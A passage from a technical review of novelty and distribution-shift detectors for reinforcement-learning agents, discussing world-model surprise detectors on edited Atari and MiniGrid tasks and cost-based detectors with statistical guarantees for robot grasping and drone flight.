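Mittag and colleagues also report how detectors perform at particular thresholds, which the Pong results do not include. When one of the lander's engines intermittently stuck, the best detector had an AUC of 0.919. At a threshold that caught 95 percent of the faulty steps, it also flagged 51 percent of the clean ones. The ensemble's best average AUC in Pong was slightly lower, at 0.897, so it may also produce many false alarms if it scores each frame separately.

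A strict threshold causes the opposite problem, late alarms. The detector with the highest average AUC, 0.874, predicts the next state from the current state and action, much as a world model does. Its threshold was the highest score on clean steps held back from training, and it took an average of 272 of a possible 334 steps to raise an alarm. A detector that summarises recent readings had a slightly lower average AUC, 0.839, but took only 49 steps.

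## World-model detectors on edited Atari games and noisy control tasks

The Pong detectors score each input separately. A detector with a world model can also respond to a familiar image that appears at the wrong moment, like the frozen paddle in Pong. Zollicoffer and colleagues built such a detector into an image-based agent and tested it on edited Atari games, DeepMind Control tasks and MiniGrid, a set of small mazes with doors, keys and lava. The Atari tests include the black, invisible and frozen cars in Freeway, so they show how detectors respond to an edited game as well as how agents cope with it.

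### The DreamerV2 world model

The agent is DreamerV2. According to the survey *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025), it was the first agent with a world model to reach human-level performance on a benchmark of 55 Atari games. It keeps a running summary of the past, hₜ, and a compact code for the present moment, zₜ. The code consists of 32 variables, each of which takes one of 32 values. At each step:

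1. The model updates its summary from the previous summary, code and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. It predicts the current code from the summary alone, as a probability distribution p(zₜ | hₜ).
3. The image xₜ arrives, and the model makes a better-informed estimate, p(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ).
4. From the summary and the code, it reconstructs the image and predicts the reward and the discount factor.
5. The policy chooses an action based on the summary and the code.

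The policy, which never receives the image itself, learns from imagined sequences of 15 steps in which the world model uses its own predictions in place of new images.

Training teaches the world model to reconstruct images and predict rewards. It also pulls the prediction in step 2 and the estimate in step 3 together, mostly by adjusting the prediction. The gap between them is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is

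KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(z) log (P(z) / Q(z)),

with the sum running over all possible codes z. The divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical, and it grows as Q gives less probability to codes that P considers likely. The divergence between the estimate in step 3 and the prediction in step 2 is called Bayesian surprise. It measures how much the image changes what the model expected from the history, and in a well-trained model it should be small during ordinary play.

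### A limit that changes with every frame

Surprise can already serve as a novelty score, but an alarm also needs a threshold. To avoid setting one by hand, Zollicoffer and colleagues calculate a new limit for each frame. They run the model again with its history replaced by zeros, written h₀, which gives four estimates of the same code:

| Estimate | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| P = p(zₜ given hₜ, xₜ) | History and image |
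| Pₕ = p(zₜ given hₜ) | History only |
| Pₓ = p(zₜ given h₀, xₜ) | Image only |
| P₀ = p(zₜ given h₀) | Neither |

The detector stays silent as long as

KL[P ‖ Pₕ] ≤ KL[P ‖ P₀] − KL[P ‖ Pₓ].

The left side is the surprise. On the right, KL[P ‖ P₀] measures how far the model is from its full estimate when it has no information, and KL[P ‖ Pₓ] measures how far it is when it has only the image. Their difference is how much the image helps when the history is missing.

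Zollicoffer and colleagues arrive at the right side by comparing cross-entropies. The cross-entropy of P and Q is −Σ P(z) log Q(z), which equals the entropy of P plus KL[P ‖ Q]. Subtracting the cross-entropy of P and Pₓ from that of P and P₀ cancels the entropy of P and leaves the two divergences. The right side can then be written as a single average,

Σ P(z) log (Pₓ(z) / P₀(z)),

which is positive when the image makes the right codes more likely.

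If this average is negative, the image has left the model further from its full estimate than having no information at all. The detector then always raises an alarm, because a KL divergence can't be negative. If the average is positive, moving one term across gives

KL[P ‖ Pₕ] + KL[P ‖ Pₓ] ≤ KL[P ‖ P₀],

so the model has to come reasonably close to its full estimate both without the image and without the history.

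The invented example below reduces the code to one variable with two values, "car ahead" and "lane clear". The first four rows give the probability of "car ahead", and the divergences use natural logarithms.

| | Unchanged frame, car ahead | Same frame, car painted black | Unchanged frame, lane clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and image (P) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| History only (Pₕ) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
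| Image only (Pₓ) | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Neither (P₀) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Surprise, KL[P ‖ Pₕ] | 0.037 | 0.382 | 0.037 |
| KL[P ‖ P₀] | 1.146 | 0.105 | 0.037 |
| KL[P ‖ Pₓ] | 0.011 | 0.054 | 0.011 |
| Limit (difference of the last two) | 1.135 | 0.051 | 0.026 |
| Alarm? | No | Yes | Yes |

With the black car, the history still indicates a car ahead, but the encoder barely recognises it in the image. The alarm is triggered both because the surprise is ten times as high as before and because the limit drops from 1.135 to 0.051.

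The comparison doesn't include the agent's action or reward. If the policy presses "up" whether the probability of a car is 0.9 or 0.4, the black paint doesn't change its play, but the detector still raises the alarm.

The last column shows a false alarm. The surprise is the same low value as in the first column, but the model already predicts a clear lane when it has no information, so the image adds little and the limit is low. A real code has 32 variables and is less likely to match the model's default prediction in all of them. In the unchanged Atari games, Zollicoffer and colleagues found that the limit stayed above the surprise as training progressed. Early in training on MiniGrid, the surprise was above the limit, and the detector treated everything as new.

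Zollicoffer and colleagues warn that the limit can fail without any novelty because KL divergence doesn't obey the rules of ordinary distance (it is not a metric). A true distance could fail in the same way, since Pₕ, Pₓ and P₀ could all lie one unit from P, and two of those distances would then add up to more than the third. The paper's formal guarantee covers an idealised model whose surprise has fallen to exactly zero. The method removes the hand-set threshold but gives up control of the false-alarm rate, which Nasvytis and colleagues fix in advance with unchanged episodes.

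### Two other detectors

Zollicoffer and colleagues also propose PP-Mare, which compares images instead of codes. The world model reconstructs the current image twice, once from the code it predicted and once from the code it estimated after receiving the real image. PP-Mare averages the absolute difference between the two reconstructions over all pixels and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a limit ε.

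This limit has to be set by hand. An earlier version of the paper, which covered only MiniGrid, used ε = 1 throughout, but *Do World Models Already Have Built-In Anomaly Detection?*, a conference poster by Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, describes ε as tuned. The average can also hide a small object. If a car covers 1 percent of the picture and the reconstructions differ only there, by 50 grey levels out of 255, the average difference is 0.5 grey levels.

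A more traditional method compares the real image with its reconstruction. It failed to detect changes to MiniGrid's rules, and no threshold seemed to separate a maze with added lava from the original. A general weakness of this approach, according to Mittag and colleagues, is that a flexible network can sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs too well.

The outside competitor is RIQN (recurrent implicit quantile network), which Danesh and Fern (2021) developed in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* for observations that consist of 4 to 28 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. A separate network with a memory learns to predict each number from earlier observations. It predicts a range of possible values instead of one best guess because some variation in an environment is random. Five such models, with eight samples each, give 40 predictions, and the novelty score is their average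 absolute distance from the actual observation.

Unlike RIQN's networks, DreamerV2's world model receives the agent's actions, so it can predict that the player will move left when the agent presses left. RIQN has to infer that movement from earlier observations. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that predictions based on the agent's actions make it clearer what is normal.

RIQN turns its scores into alarms with a cumulative sum, which Mittag and colleagues write as

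gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − v − k).

Here eₜ is the latest score, v is the average score in unchanged episodes, and k is a small allowance that keeps ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. Suppose v = 1, k = 0.2 and the alarm threshold is 1. Scores of 1.1, 0.9, 1.6, 1.7 and 1.5 give sums of 0, 0, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.2, so the alarm comes at the fifth step. If a single score of 1.6 is followed by scores of 1, the sum rises to 0.4 and returns to 0 two steps later.

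Danesh and Fern set the threshold to 0.01 and the allowance to 0.0018. RIQN then raised alarms on 7 to 17 percent of unchanged steps, depending on the task and the type of change in the test. They consider rates around 10 percent too high for practical use. The earlier version of the Zollicoffer paper gives the recommended threshold as 1, a hundred times higher. Different scaling of the observations might explain the gap, but it is unclear whether RIQN was tested with a fair setting.

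It may not have been the strongest competitor either. Nasvytis and colleagues call another detector, the Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model, the state of the art, and report that it beat the others in almost every environment in a set with altered dynamics.

### The edits and the measures

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained each agent in the unchanged environment until its policy was close to the best possible, then introduced a change partway through every test episode. The agents didn't learn during the tests. The last column of the table describes each change in this report's terms, because Zollicoffer and colleagues treat them all as novelties.

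| Environment | Edit | First changed step | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Cars turn black | 100 | Appearance only |
| Freeway | Cars turn invisible but keep moving | 100 | Visible information |
| Freeway | Cars reset and stop | 100 | Rules |
| Boxing | The boxers trade places in the picture | 300 | Appearance only |
| Boxing | The boxers look identical | 300 | Visible information, in part |
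| Kangaroo | The difficulty switches to the hardest | 300 | Probably rules |
| DeepMind Control | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 5 or 30 | 30 | Appearance, perhaps some information |

The edit that freezes the cars first resets them to other positions, which gives a detector an extra cue in the first changed frame. Freezing the cars in place would make the comparison with black cars fairer.

When an edit swaps the boxers in the image, an agent can in principle undo the swap, since both are still visible. When an edit makes the boxers identical, they are harder to tell apart because a single frame no longer shows which one the agent controls. An agent that remembers where each boxer stood can keep track of them for a while, and it can also press a button and see which one moves. The effect of this edit therefore depends on the agent's memory.

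With the boxing edits, an alarm might also fade while the change is still there. DreamerV2 adds each new image to its history, so after a few frames with the boxers swapped, its predictions might start from the swapped picture and the surprise could fall. It would probably rise again when the boxers' movements didn't match the agent's button presses. This wouldn't affect a detector that halts the agent at the first alarm, but one that scores every changed step could do worse.

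The noise levels are fairly low. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, standard deviations of 5 and 30 are about 2 and 12 percent of the range, so the "strong" noise here only matches the second-weakest level in the Pong test.

Zollicoffer and colleagues calculate the AUC for their KL detector from the surprise score alone, without the frame-by-frame limit. A detector that compared the same score with a fixed threshold would therefore have the same AUC. The benefit of the limit can appear only in measures that depend on actual alarms, such as the delay and the false-positive rate.

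The delay metric is the absolute difference between the time of the alarm and the time of the change, so an alarm three steps early counts the same as one three steps late, even though the early one is a false alarm. The false-positive rate comes from separate runs in the unchanged environment.

The paper gives the test size as both 300 episodes and 50,000 steps. Together, these figures imply an average of 167 steps per episode, which is hard to reconcile with Boxing, where the change doesn't occur until step 300. The two figures may describe different measurements.

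### Black cars score as high as frozen ones

All three detectors reached an AUC of at least 0.99 on the black cars in Freeway, and each one's AUC was at least as high as on the frozen cars.

This is a success by Zollicoffer and colleagues' definition of novelty. But the AUC doesn't distinguish the repainted game, which keeps its original rules, from the frozen one, which doesn't. An operator who received an alarm with a very high novelty score couldn't tell whether the cars had changed color or stopped moving. The size of the AUC also doesn't indicate which change is worse for the agent.

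The results also don't show that the detectors can't separate the two changes. Each AUC compares changed steps with unchanged ones, and none compares black cars with frozen cars. Suppose unchanged steps score between 0 and 1, frozen-car steps between 2 and 4, and black-car steps between 5 and 9. Both changes then have an AUC of 1 against normal play. A test for detecting frozen cars while accepting black cars would give an AUC of 0, because every black-car step scores higher than every frozen-car step. If the frozen-car and black-car ranges were swapped, that test would give an AUC of 1, but the AUCs against normal play would not change. Comparing the two groups' scores directly would show whether the detectors separate them, without running any more games.

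The similar results probably have different causes. A black car poorly matches the codes that the encoder learned from ordinary cars, so surprise should be high from the first changed image. A frozen car looks familiar but stays still when the model predicts movement. RIQN and PP-Mare can also detect both kinds of mismatch. Surprise adds the two into one number, which doesn't show how much came from each.

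The KL detector's near-perfect score on invisible cars is easier to justify, because that edit hides what the agent needs.

An alarm at Kangaroo's hardest difficulty is as hard to interpret as one in an unfamiliar Atari flavour. The Freeway comparison is more informative because the black-car edit changes only one property.

### Delays, false alarms and weak noise

The poster reports that world-model detectors raised alarms sooner than earlier methods across the environments and had a lower average false-positive rate. In the earlier MiniGrid experiments, the average delay was less than one step for the KL detector and PP-Mare, and between 0 and 6 steps for RIQN. Zollicoffer and colleagues point out that RIQN's average doesn't account for the many changes it missed in the maze with added lava.

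The KL detector's false-positive rate on the unchanged maze was at most 0.0001 percent, or one in a million steps. If that test lasted 50,000 steps like the others, this would amount to at most 0.05 alarms, so the detector presumably raised none. That is encouraging, but 50,000 steps are too few to establish a rate that low, especially since steps in the same episode resemble one another.

The AUCs varied much more in these experiments than in Freeway. The first four changes in the table are visual, and the other four alter the rules or the agent's available actions but not the maze's appearance.

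| Change in MiniGrid | KL surprise | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava added | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Door replaced with empty space | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Empty maze with a goal | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Coloured items to collect | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Door no longer opens | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Key can't be picked up | 0.78 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Agent moved to a random place | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
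| Agent can only turn | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

The surprise score had the highest AUC for six of the eight changes. PP-Mare was slightly ahead on added lava, and RIQN had a perfect score on the key that can't be picked up. But RIQN did no better than guessing when the maze was full of coloured items, which a person would notice at once, so visual changes are not always easy to detect. The near-perfect scores on black cars may be partly because ten cars change colour at the same moment in Freeway.

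Detection of the missing door depended heavily on the alarm rule. Surprise ranked the changed steps well, with an AUC of 0.94, but the KL limit flagged only 14 percent of them. That is enough if the first alarm stops the agent, but poor if an operator wants to know whether the change is still present. In the empty maze, the detector flagged 95 percent of the changed steps, but only 60 percent of its alarms were correct. The very low false-positive rate therefore applies to the original maze, not to every ordinary view in an altered one.

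Zollicoffer and colleagues attribute RIQN's low AUCs partly to its untuned alarm threshold. But AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the low values must come from the scores themselves.

RIQN did better than the world-model detectors in some of the tests with weak noise in DeepMind Control, possibly because it compares its predictions with the observation itself, so small random errors add directly to its score. DreamerV2's encoder first compresses the image into a code, which may remove light noise. Strong noise is more likely to change the code.

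RIQN's lead is an advantage if the noise lowers the agent's score, because the world-model detector is then missing a real problem. But DreamerV2's policy acts on the same codes as the detector, so missing noise that leaves those codes unchanged does no harm, as with an invariant encoder.

The first steps of an episode are another source of false alarms. DreamerV2 starts each episode with an arbitrary history, so its early predictions are poor. The scores of both world-model detectors therefore tend to be higher for the first few steps and then drop quickly, while RIQN's scores fluctuate and stay higher in all but one of the environments. The noise begins at step 30, after the world-model detectors' scores have dropped. Some of the physical changes in DeepMind Control, such as longer limbs and higher friction, begin at step 1, when high scores are partly due to the start of the episode.

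### No scores for the agents

Zollicoffer and colleagues don't report their agents' scores under any of the edits. They write only that they expect the trained policy to be "sub-optimal" in the changed environments. Without scores, we can't tell whether a given edit harmed the agents, or whether an alarm was correct by the standard of task-driven detection.

Results for other agents don't show how these edits would affect DreamerV2. Black cars hurt some of the agents that Blüml and colleagues tested much more than others, and DreamerV2 was not among those tested. The effect of stopped cars is even harder to predict. Delfosse and colleagues write that stopped cars allow any agent to cross safely, but some agents no longer scored at all.

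Danesh and Fern measured performance by running each trained policy 1,000 times under every change. Four of the changes corrupt the agent's sensors, for example by adding noise or setting a reading to zero. The other four alter the dynamics through wind, gravity or the properties of the agent's body. The table shows the average score for each group, and higher is better.

| Task | Score, unchanged | Score, sensor changes | Score, dynamics changes | RIQN's AUC, sensor | RIQN's AUC, dynamics |
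|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −79 | −94 | −111 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| CartPole | 500 | 435 | 409 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| LunarLander | 214 | 147 | 104 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Ant | 3,297 | 2,186 | 2,009 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,821 | 2,070 | 2,005 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Hopper | 2,678 | 1,896 | 1,539 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Walker2D | 2,241 | 1,698 | 1,450 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

The dynamics changes harmed performance more than the sensor changes in all seven tasks, but RIQN detected them less well in six, so the changes that are easiest to detect need not be the most harmful. Walker2D is the exception, and RIQN's AUC for sensor changes there looks odd because two simpler detectors in the same comparison scored at least 0.99. In LunarLander, the policy lost about half its score under the dynamics changes, which RIQN detected with an AUC of 0.82, and less than a third under the sensor changes, which it detected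 with an AUC of 1.00.

These agents received numbers instead of images. Danesh and Fern chose changes that did not make the policy fail at once, because immediate failure is trivial to detect. Every type of change still lowered the average score, so their test contains no harmless cases either. But it shows that recording the agent's score is feasible. Zollicoffer and colleagues already let their agents play in every edited environment, so they could have added up the rewards from the same episodes.

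### Surprise and the policy's confidence

When an agent's score is missing, its policy may not be enough to show that the agent is in trouble. Zollicoffer and colleagues compared surprise with the policy's entropy, which is low when the policy gives one action most of the probability and high when it spreads probability across actions. They found only a weak relationship throughout training, whether or not the detector flagged a novelty. They conclude that the policy alone may not reveal that a new transition has occurred.

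*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* assumes that a policy lacks confidence wherever the world model's error is high, since both learned from the same data. The weak relationship that Zollicoffer and colleagues measured doesn't support this assumption, at least if confidence means low entropy. A confident policy can also be wrong. For example, an agent that mistakes a black car for empty road may press "up" with high confidence.

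*ATLAS* (2026) checks novelty scores against failure rather than entropy. It runs an unchanged planner for 200 episodes, records novelty scores at every step from several layers of a frozen world model, and measures how well each score predicts plan failure. It also calculates a score from the true state of the environment, which shows how far the failures are due to unfamiliar situations. If the true-state score predicts failure well and the score from the model's own code doesn't, the code has lost information about what is going wrong. The same comparison on Freeway would show whether high surprise at black cars is associated with lost points.

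Some of the same researchers later did measure performance under visual noise in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025), using the newer DreamerV3 agent in a driving simulator and in safety tests for simulated robots. They found that surprise grew in proportion to the strength of the noise, and that noise typically lowered the agents' rewards. They acknowledge, though, that noise may not affect the agent's choice of action. As with the graded distractors in the Distracting Control Suite, a score that rises with the noise doesn't show that the detector responds to a drop in the agent's performance.

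The agent uses the detector to decide what to ignore. When it has several cameras or sensors, it looks for the combination that causes the least surprise and uses only that. When it has only one camera, it rejects badly corrupted images and acts on the world model's predictions until an acceptable image arrives. In a four-lane driving task, this method scored highest under every type of noise tested, and corrupting more of the frames hurt performance more than corrupting each frame more heavily.

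An agent that rejects surprising images in favor of its own predictions could discard the frames that show a pedestrian stepping into the road, because those are surprising too. The single-camera method also returns to a hand-set threshold, five standard deviations above the average reconstruction error in normal driving.

### Alarms at views the agent never explored

A world model learns only from what its agent encounters. As the policy improves, the agent visits fewer parts of its environment, and the model may never learn what the rest looks like. The detector can then flag ordinary observations from those unfamiliar parts as novel.

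Zollicoffer and colleagues describe a MiniGrid maze in which the agent starts on the left and has to pass through a door to reach a goal on the right. It soon learns to go straight to the goal, so it has no reason to turn round and look at the back of the door. If a test starts the agent on the right, it sees the back of the door and the detector raises an alarm, even though the door was there throughout training and the agent could have seen it from behind.

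The detector's accuracy in this case was 0.49, about the same as random guessing. When Zollicoffer and colleagues trained another agent from both sides of the maze, accuracy rose to 0.91. The maze and the detection method were the same, so most of the original errors came from the first agent's narrow experience.

They regard the original alarms as technically correct, since the view was new to the model, but admit that users do not always want such alarms. They leave open whether novelty should be defined relative to the environment or to the agent's beliefs. This matters to an operator responding to an alarm, because a changed environment may need repair, while an unexplored one only calls for more training.

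Wider exploration during training would help the detector recognise the back of a door, but someone has to realise in advance that the agent might start on the other side. In most buildings or streets, an agent can't train on every possible view. As an agent gets better at taking the shortest route, such a detector will flag more of the agent's surroundings as new when something pushes it off that route.

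## A robot detector that responds only to worse performance

The detectors described so far use observations or an agent's internal features, so they may raise an alarm at a harmless change. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector that ignores the images and monitors only how well the robot performs.

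The paper's example is a drone whose policy is insensitive to colour and lighting. Its detector should raise an alarm only for changes that matter to the task, such as more densely packed obstacles, and not for changes in colour or lighting.

### When a new place counts as different

Each trial takes place in an environment E, which here means whatever surrounds the robot in that trial, such as a room full of obstacles, a mug on a table or a gust of wind. The policy π incurs a cost C_E(π) between 0 and 1, where 0 is best. The training environments come from a distribution D and those in the new place from a distribution D′. Farid and colleagues count D′ as different only if the expected cost is higher there:

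C_D′(π) > C_D(π).

If the expected cost is the same or lower, D′ counts as within the training distribution, however unusual it looks.

### A limit on the expected training cost

The robot can't know C_D(π) exactly, because it trains in a limited number of environments and its policy may suit those too closely. Farid and colleagues calculate an upper limit using PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"):

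1. Before using the training environments, choose a probability distribution P₀ over possible policies, for example over the weights of a network.
2. Train in m environments, which turns P₀ into a new distribution P.
3. Draw one policy π from P and keep it.
4. Calculate its average cost in the training environments, C_S(π), and add an allowance:

C̄ = C_S(π) + √( [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / 2m ).

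With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected training cost is no higher than C̄, which is the average cost on the training environments plus an allowance. Training minimises this sum, not just the average cost. The allowance grows with the Rényi divergence D₂, which measures how far training has moved the distribution of policies, because a larger move allows a closer fit to the particular training environments. It shrinks as the number of environments increases. With δ = 0.01 and no move, the allowance is 0.14 for 500 environments and 0.033 for 10,000.

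The detector would work with any valid upper limit, so it could also monitor an existing policy. If an experimenter ran that policy in 10,000 environments that it had not trained in, a standard inequality would give an allowance of about 0.015. PAC-Bayes theory is most useful when environments are scarce and training needs all of them.

### Two tests and a small example

The robot performs n trials in the new place, and the detector calculates their average cost, C_S′. The detector can then apply either of two tests.

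The p-value test asks how likely such a high average would be if the new place were no worse than the training environments. Let τ be the amount by which C_S′ exceeds C̄, or 0 if it doesn't. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, gives

p ≤ exp(−2nτ²).

The detector raises an alarm if the right side is at most a chosen level, here 0.05.

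The confidence-interval test calculates a lower limit on the increase in expected cost,

ΔC = C_S′ − C̄ − √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n),

and raises an alarm if this is positive. Its false-positive rate is at most δ + δ′, where δ covers the chance that C̄ is wrong and δ′ the chance that the trials are unrepresentative.

In a hypothetical example, a robot arm with a cost limit of 0.10 attempts ten grasps in a new kitchen. A failed grasp costs 1 and a successful one costs 0. The confidence-interval test uses δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.04.

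| Failed grasps | Average cost | Limit on p | ΔC | p-value test | Confidence-interval test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.165 | −0.101 | No alarm | No alarm |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.041 | −0.001 | Alarm | No alarm |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.007 | 0.099 | Alarm | Alarm |

A robot that normally fails at most one grasp in ten can therefore fail four out of ten without triggering an alarm. Both tests compare the average cost with C̄ plus a margin. With ten trials, the margin is 0.387 for the p-value test and 0.401 for the other, which is why they disagree at five failures. With 100 trials, the margins shrink to about 0.12 and 0.13.

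The extended version of the paper, from 2023, adds a lower limit on the training cost so that the detector can also declare a new place to be within the training distribution. If neither declaration is justified, the detector returns "unknown". Declaring a place within the distribution usually takes many trials when the policy is good. If the lower limit on the policy's training cost is 0.05, for example, the confidence-interval test needs 644 trials with zero cost before it can do so.

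Farid and colleagues also guarantee a maximum false-negative rate, but they count a false negative only when the detector classifies a harmful place as within the training distribution. An "unknown" verdict never counts as an error, so a detector that always returned "unknown" would satisfy both guarantees but miss every harmful change.

### Grasping mugs and bowls

Farid and colleagues trained a robot arm to pick up mugs in simulation, using 500 simulated mugs placed within a square 10 cm wide. The policy receives a depth map, an image that records distances instead of colours, from a camera above the table. A grasp succeeds if the arm lifts the mug by 10 cm without the gripper's palm touching it. A success scores 0 and a failure scores 1.

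Farid and colleagues report a cost limit of 0.1 with δ = 0.01, but the formula gives at least 0.14 for 500 environments. They may have rounded the limit or used a tighter inequality that appears in their proof. The difference matters with so few trials, because five failures in the invented example would not trigger either test if the limit were 0.14.

They then placed the mugs in larger and larger squares, using ten grasps per test. In simulation, the detectors raised alarms when the square was 40 or 50 cm wide. On a real arm, both detectors raised an alarm only at 50 cm. When bowls replaced the mugs, the detectors needed four grasps to raise an alarm in simulation and three on the real arm. The detectors raised no alarm for mugs placed as in training.

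The bowl results show the detector's output after each grasp, but the guarantee applies to a number of trials chosen in advance. Checking after every trial creates more chances for a false alarm, so the false-positive rate could exceed the stated 5 percent. Farid and colleagues leave environments that arrive one at a time to future work.

### A change that hardly affects the drone's cost

The drone experiment includes the comparison that matters most here. A network receives a depth image of 50 by 50 pixels and chooses one of several prerecorded manoeuvres to fly past a group of cylindrical obstacles. If the closest obstacle is at distance d, the flight costs

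max(0, 1 − d/d_thresh).

With a threshold of 500 mm, a flight that passes 200 mm from an obstacle has a cost of 0.6, and any flight that stays at least 500 mm away has a cost of zero. Farid and colleagues used 10,000 simulated environments to train the initial distribution of policies and another 10,000 to refine it and calculate the cost limit. Each environment contained nine obstacles and at least one gap wide enough to fly through.

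Farid, Veer and Majumdar compared their tests with two common detectors that use the policy network's output. The network gives each manoeuvre a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) treats a low value for the highest probability as a sign of unfamiliar input, while MaxLogit uses the highest raw score. In the earlier version of the paper, *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, these detectors average their outputs over the same ten environments as the cost tests. Their thresholds allow false alarms in 5 percent of the training environments.

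The researchers tested a change that should not matter by replacing the usual obstacles with four placed at random. The expected cost fell by only 0.02. The table shows how often each detector raised an alarm.

| Detector | First version | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 95.7% | 100% |
| MaxLogit | 50.9% | 98.6% |
| Cost tests | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The extended version used a cost threshold of 500 mm instead of 300 mm and trained a separate policy for each threshold. These differences may explain why MaxLogit's alarm rate almost doubled. A detector that uses the network's output can evidently respond very differently to the same change after the network is retrained.

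The cost tests' low alarm rate is partly a result of their design. They use only ten costs, not the number of obstacles, so they can detect the change only if it affects those costs. Their wide margin also makes alarms rare whenever the expected cost is close to its usual value. The experiment confirms that the tests work as intended, but almost any other change with the same effect on cost would have produced a similar result.

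MSP and MaxLogit, by contrast, are meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, and an environment with four obstacles instead of nine is unfamiliar. Their alarms would therefore be correct under the definition that Zollicoffer and colleagues use. However, they also raised false alarms in more than 5 percent of tests on fresh environments from the training distribution.

In tests with 2,000 sets of ten environments at each difficulty setting, MSP and MaxLogit raised alarms even when the new environments were much easier, while the cost tests did not. When the expected cost rose slightly, MSP and MaxLogit detected a larger share of the changes than the cost tests, which usually raised no alarm until the increase was substantial.

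The 0.1 percent result doesn't directly test the requirement about colour and lighting either. Removing obstacles changes the physical layout as well as the image, and colour and lighting never varied in these experiments. The drone's depth images contain no colour. Even for the real drone, a computer generated them from obstacle positions recorded by motion capture, so new lighting would not have altered them directly.

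### Real flights with narrow gaps and wind

Farid and colleagues flew the real drone ten times in each of several conditions, with a cost threshold of 300 mm. Neither environments with fewer obstacles nor the move from simulation to the real drone triggered an alarm.

Narrower gaps did not trigger an alarm either, although the researchers had designed these environments to be harder. The limit on p was 0.19, well above 0.05, and ΔC was −0.11. The first version gives a cost limit of 0.222 for this threshold, so both results imply an average cost of about 0.51. The extended version uses 50,000 simulated environments to estimate an expected training cost of 0.149, probably for the same policy. If so, the average cost more than tripled, but the detector's result was still inconclusive.

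Wind from a fan triggered an alarm at the highest setting, about 5 metres per second. The depth image doesn't show wind, so MSP and MaxLogit would have nothing to detect when the policy chooses a manoeuvre. The cost tests respond because the wind pushes the drone closer to obstacles.

### Applying the tests to black cars

The Freeway scores from Blüml and colleagues can illustrate how the cost tests might treat a purely visual change. Suppose a score of 34 points has a cost of 0, a score of 0 has a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 0.05 above each agent's usual cost. The next table treats the published averages as expected scores and applies the p-value test to ten games. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

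| Learning algorithm | Usual cost | Cost with black cars | Average cost needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| C51 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| IMPALA | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

The detector would probably raise an alarm for DQN, might raise one for C51 and probably would not for IMPALA. The IMPALA agents do lose points, but the test would need about 160 games before the expected effect of this loss reached the alarm level, so the lack of an alarm after ten games would not show that the new colour was harmless to them.

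### Waiting for the cost

A detector that responds only to worse performance can't warn before the robot has acted in the new place. In the invented grasping example, a single failure gives a limit on p of 0.20, so an alarm requires at least two failures in a row. With the drone's limit of 0.222, an alarm requires at least three flights, even if every one crashes.

Near misses can help the detector raise an alarm when the cost is graded. For the drone, the p-value test would trigger at an average cost of about 0.61 over ten flights, which corresponds to passing about 12 cm from the nearest obstacle on each flight. An operator could therefore receive an alarm without a crash. The grasping cost has no intermediate values, so the detector can respond only after grasps fail.

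Farid and colleagues acknowledge the delay and suggest that a future detector could use predicted costs, so that the robot might not have to fail first. They also consider it a fairly mild assumption that a robot can measure its cost after each trial, since a depth sensor can record the closest obstacle and a camera or force sensor can check a grasp. The assumption is reasonable for these two tasks but harder to meet for a delivery robot that leaves a parcel at the wrong door and has no sensor to detect the mistake.

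The detector also ignores changes that lower the cost. In the first version, Farid and colleagues say that their method could be modified to detect lower costs too, but that higher costs matter more in practice. In the extended version, the detector can classify a new place as no worse than training, but this result doesn't distinguish an easier place from an unchanged one. A lower measured cost can also be misleading. If a faulty depth sensor overestimates distances, dangerous flights will look unusually safe.

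Even when every measurement is correct, the average cost can fall while crashes become more common. Suppose each training flight passes 240 mm from an obstacle, which gives a cost of 0.2 with the 300 mm threshold. In a new place, nine flights out of ten stay well clear and the tenth crashes. The expected cost falls to 0.1, so the new place counts as no worse under the definition. Weighting crashes much more heavily than near misses in the cost function would avoid this, but someone has to choose the weights before the robot is deployed.

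### Predicting a failure from images

Some of the same researchers later came closer to an early warning. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) trained a separate network to predict from recent images whether the current trial would fail. The method works with any existing policy. They ran the policy in many training environments, recorded which trials failed, and trained the network on the images and outcomes.

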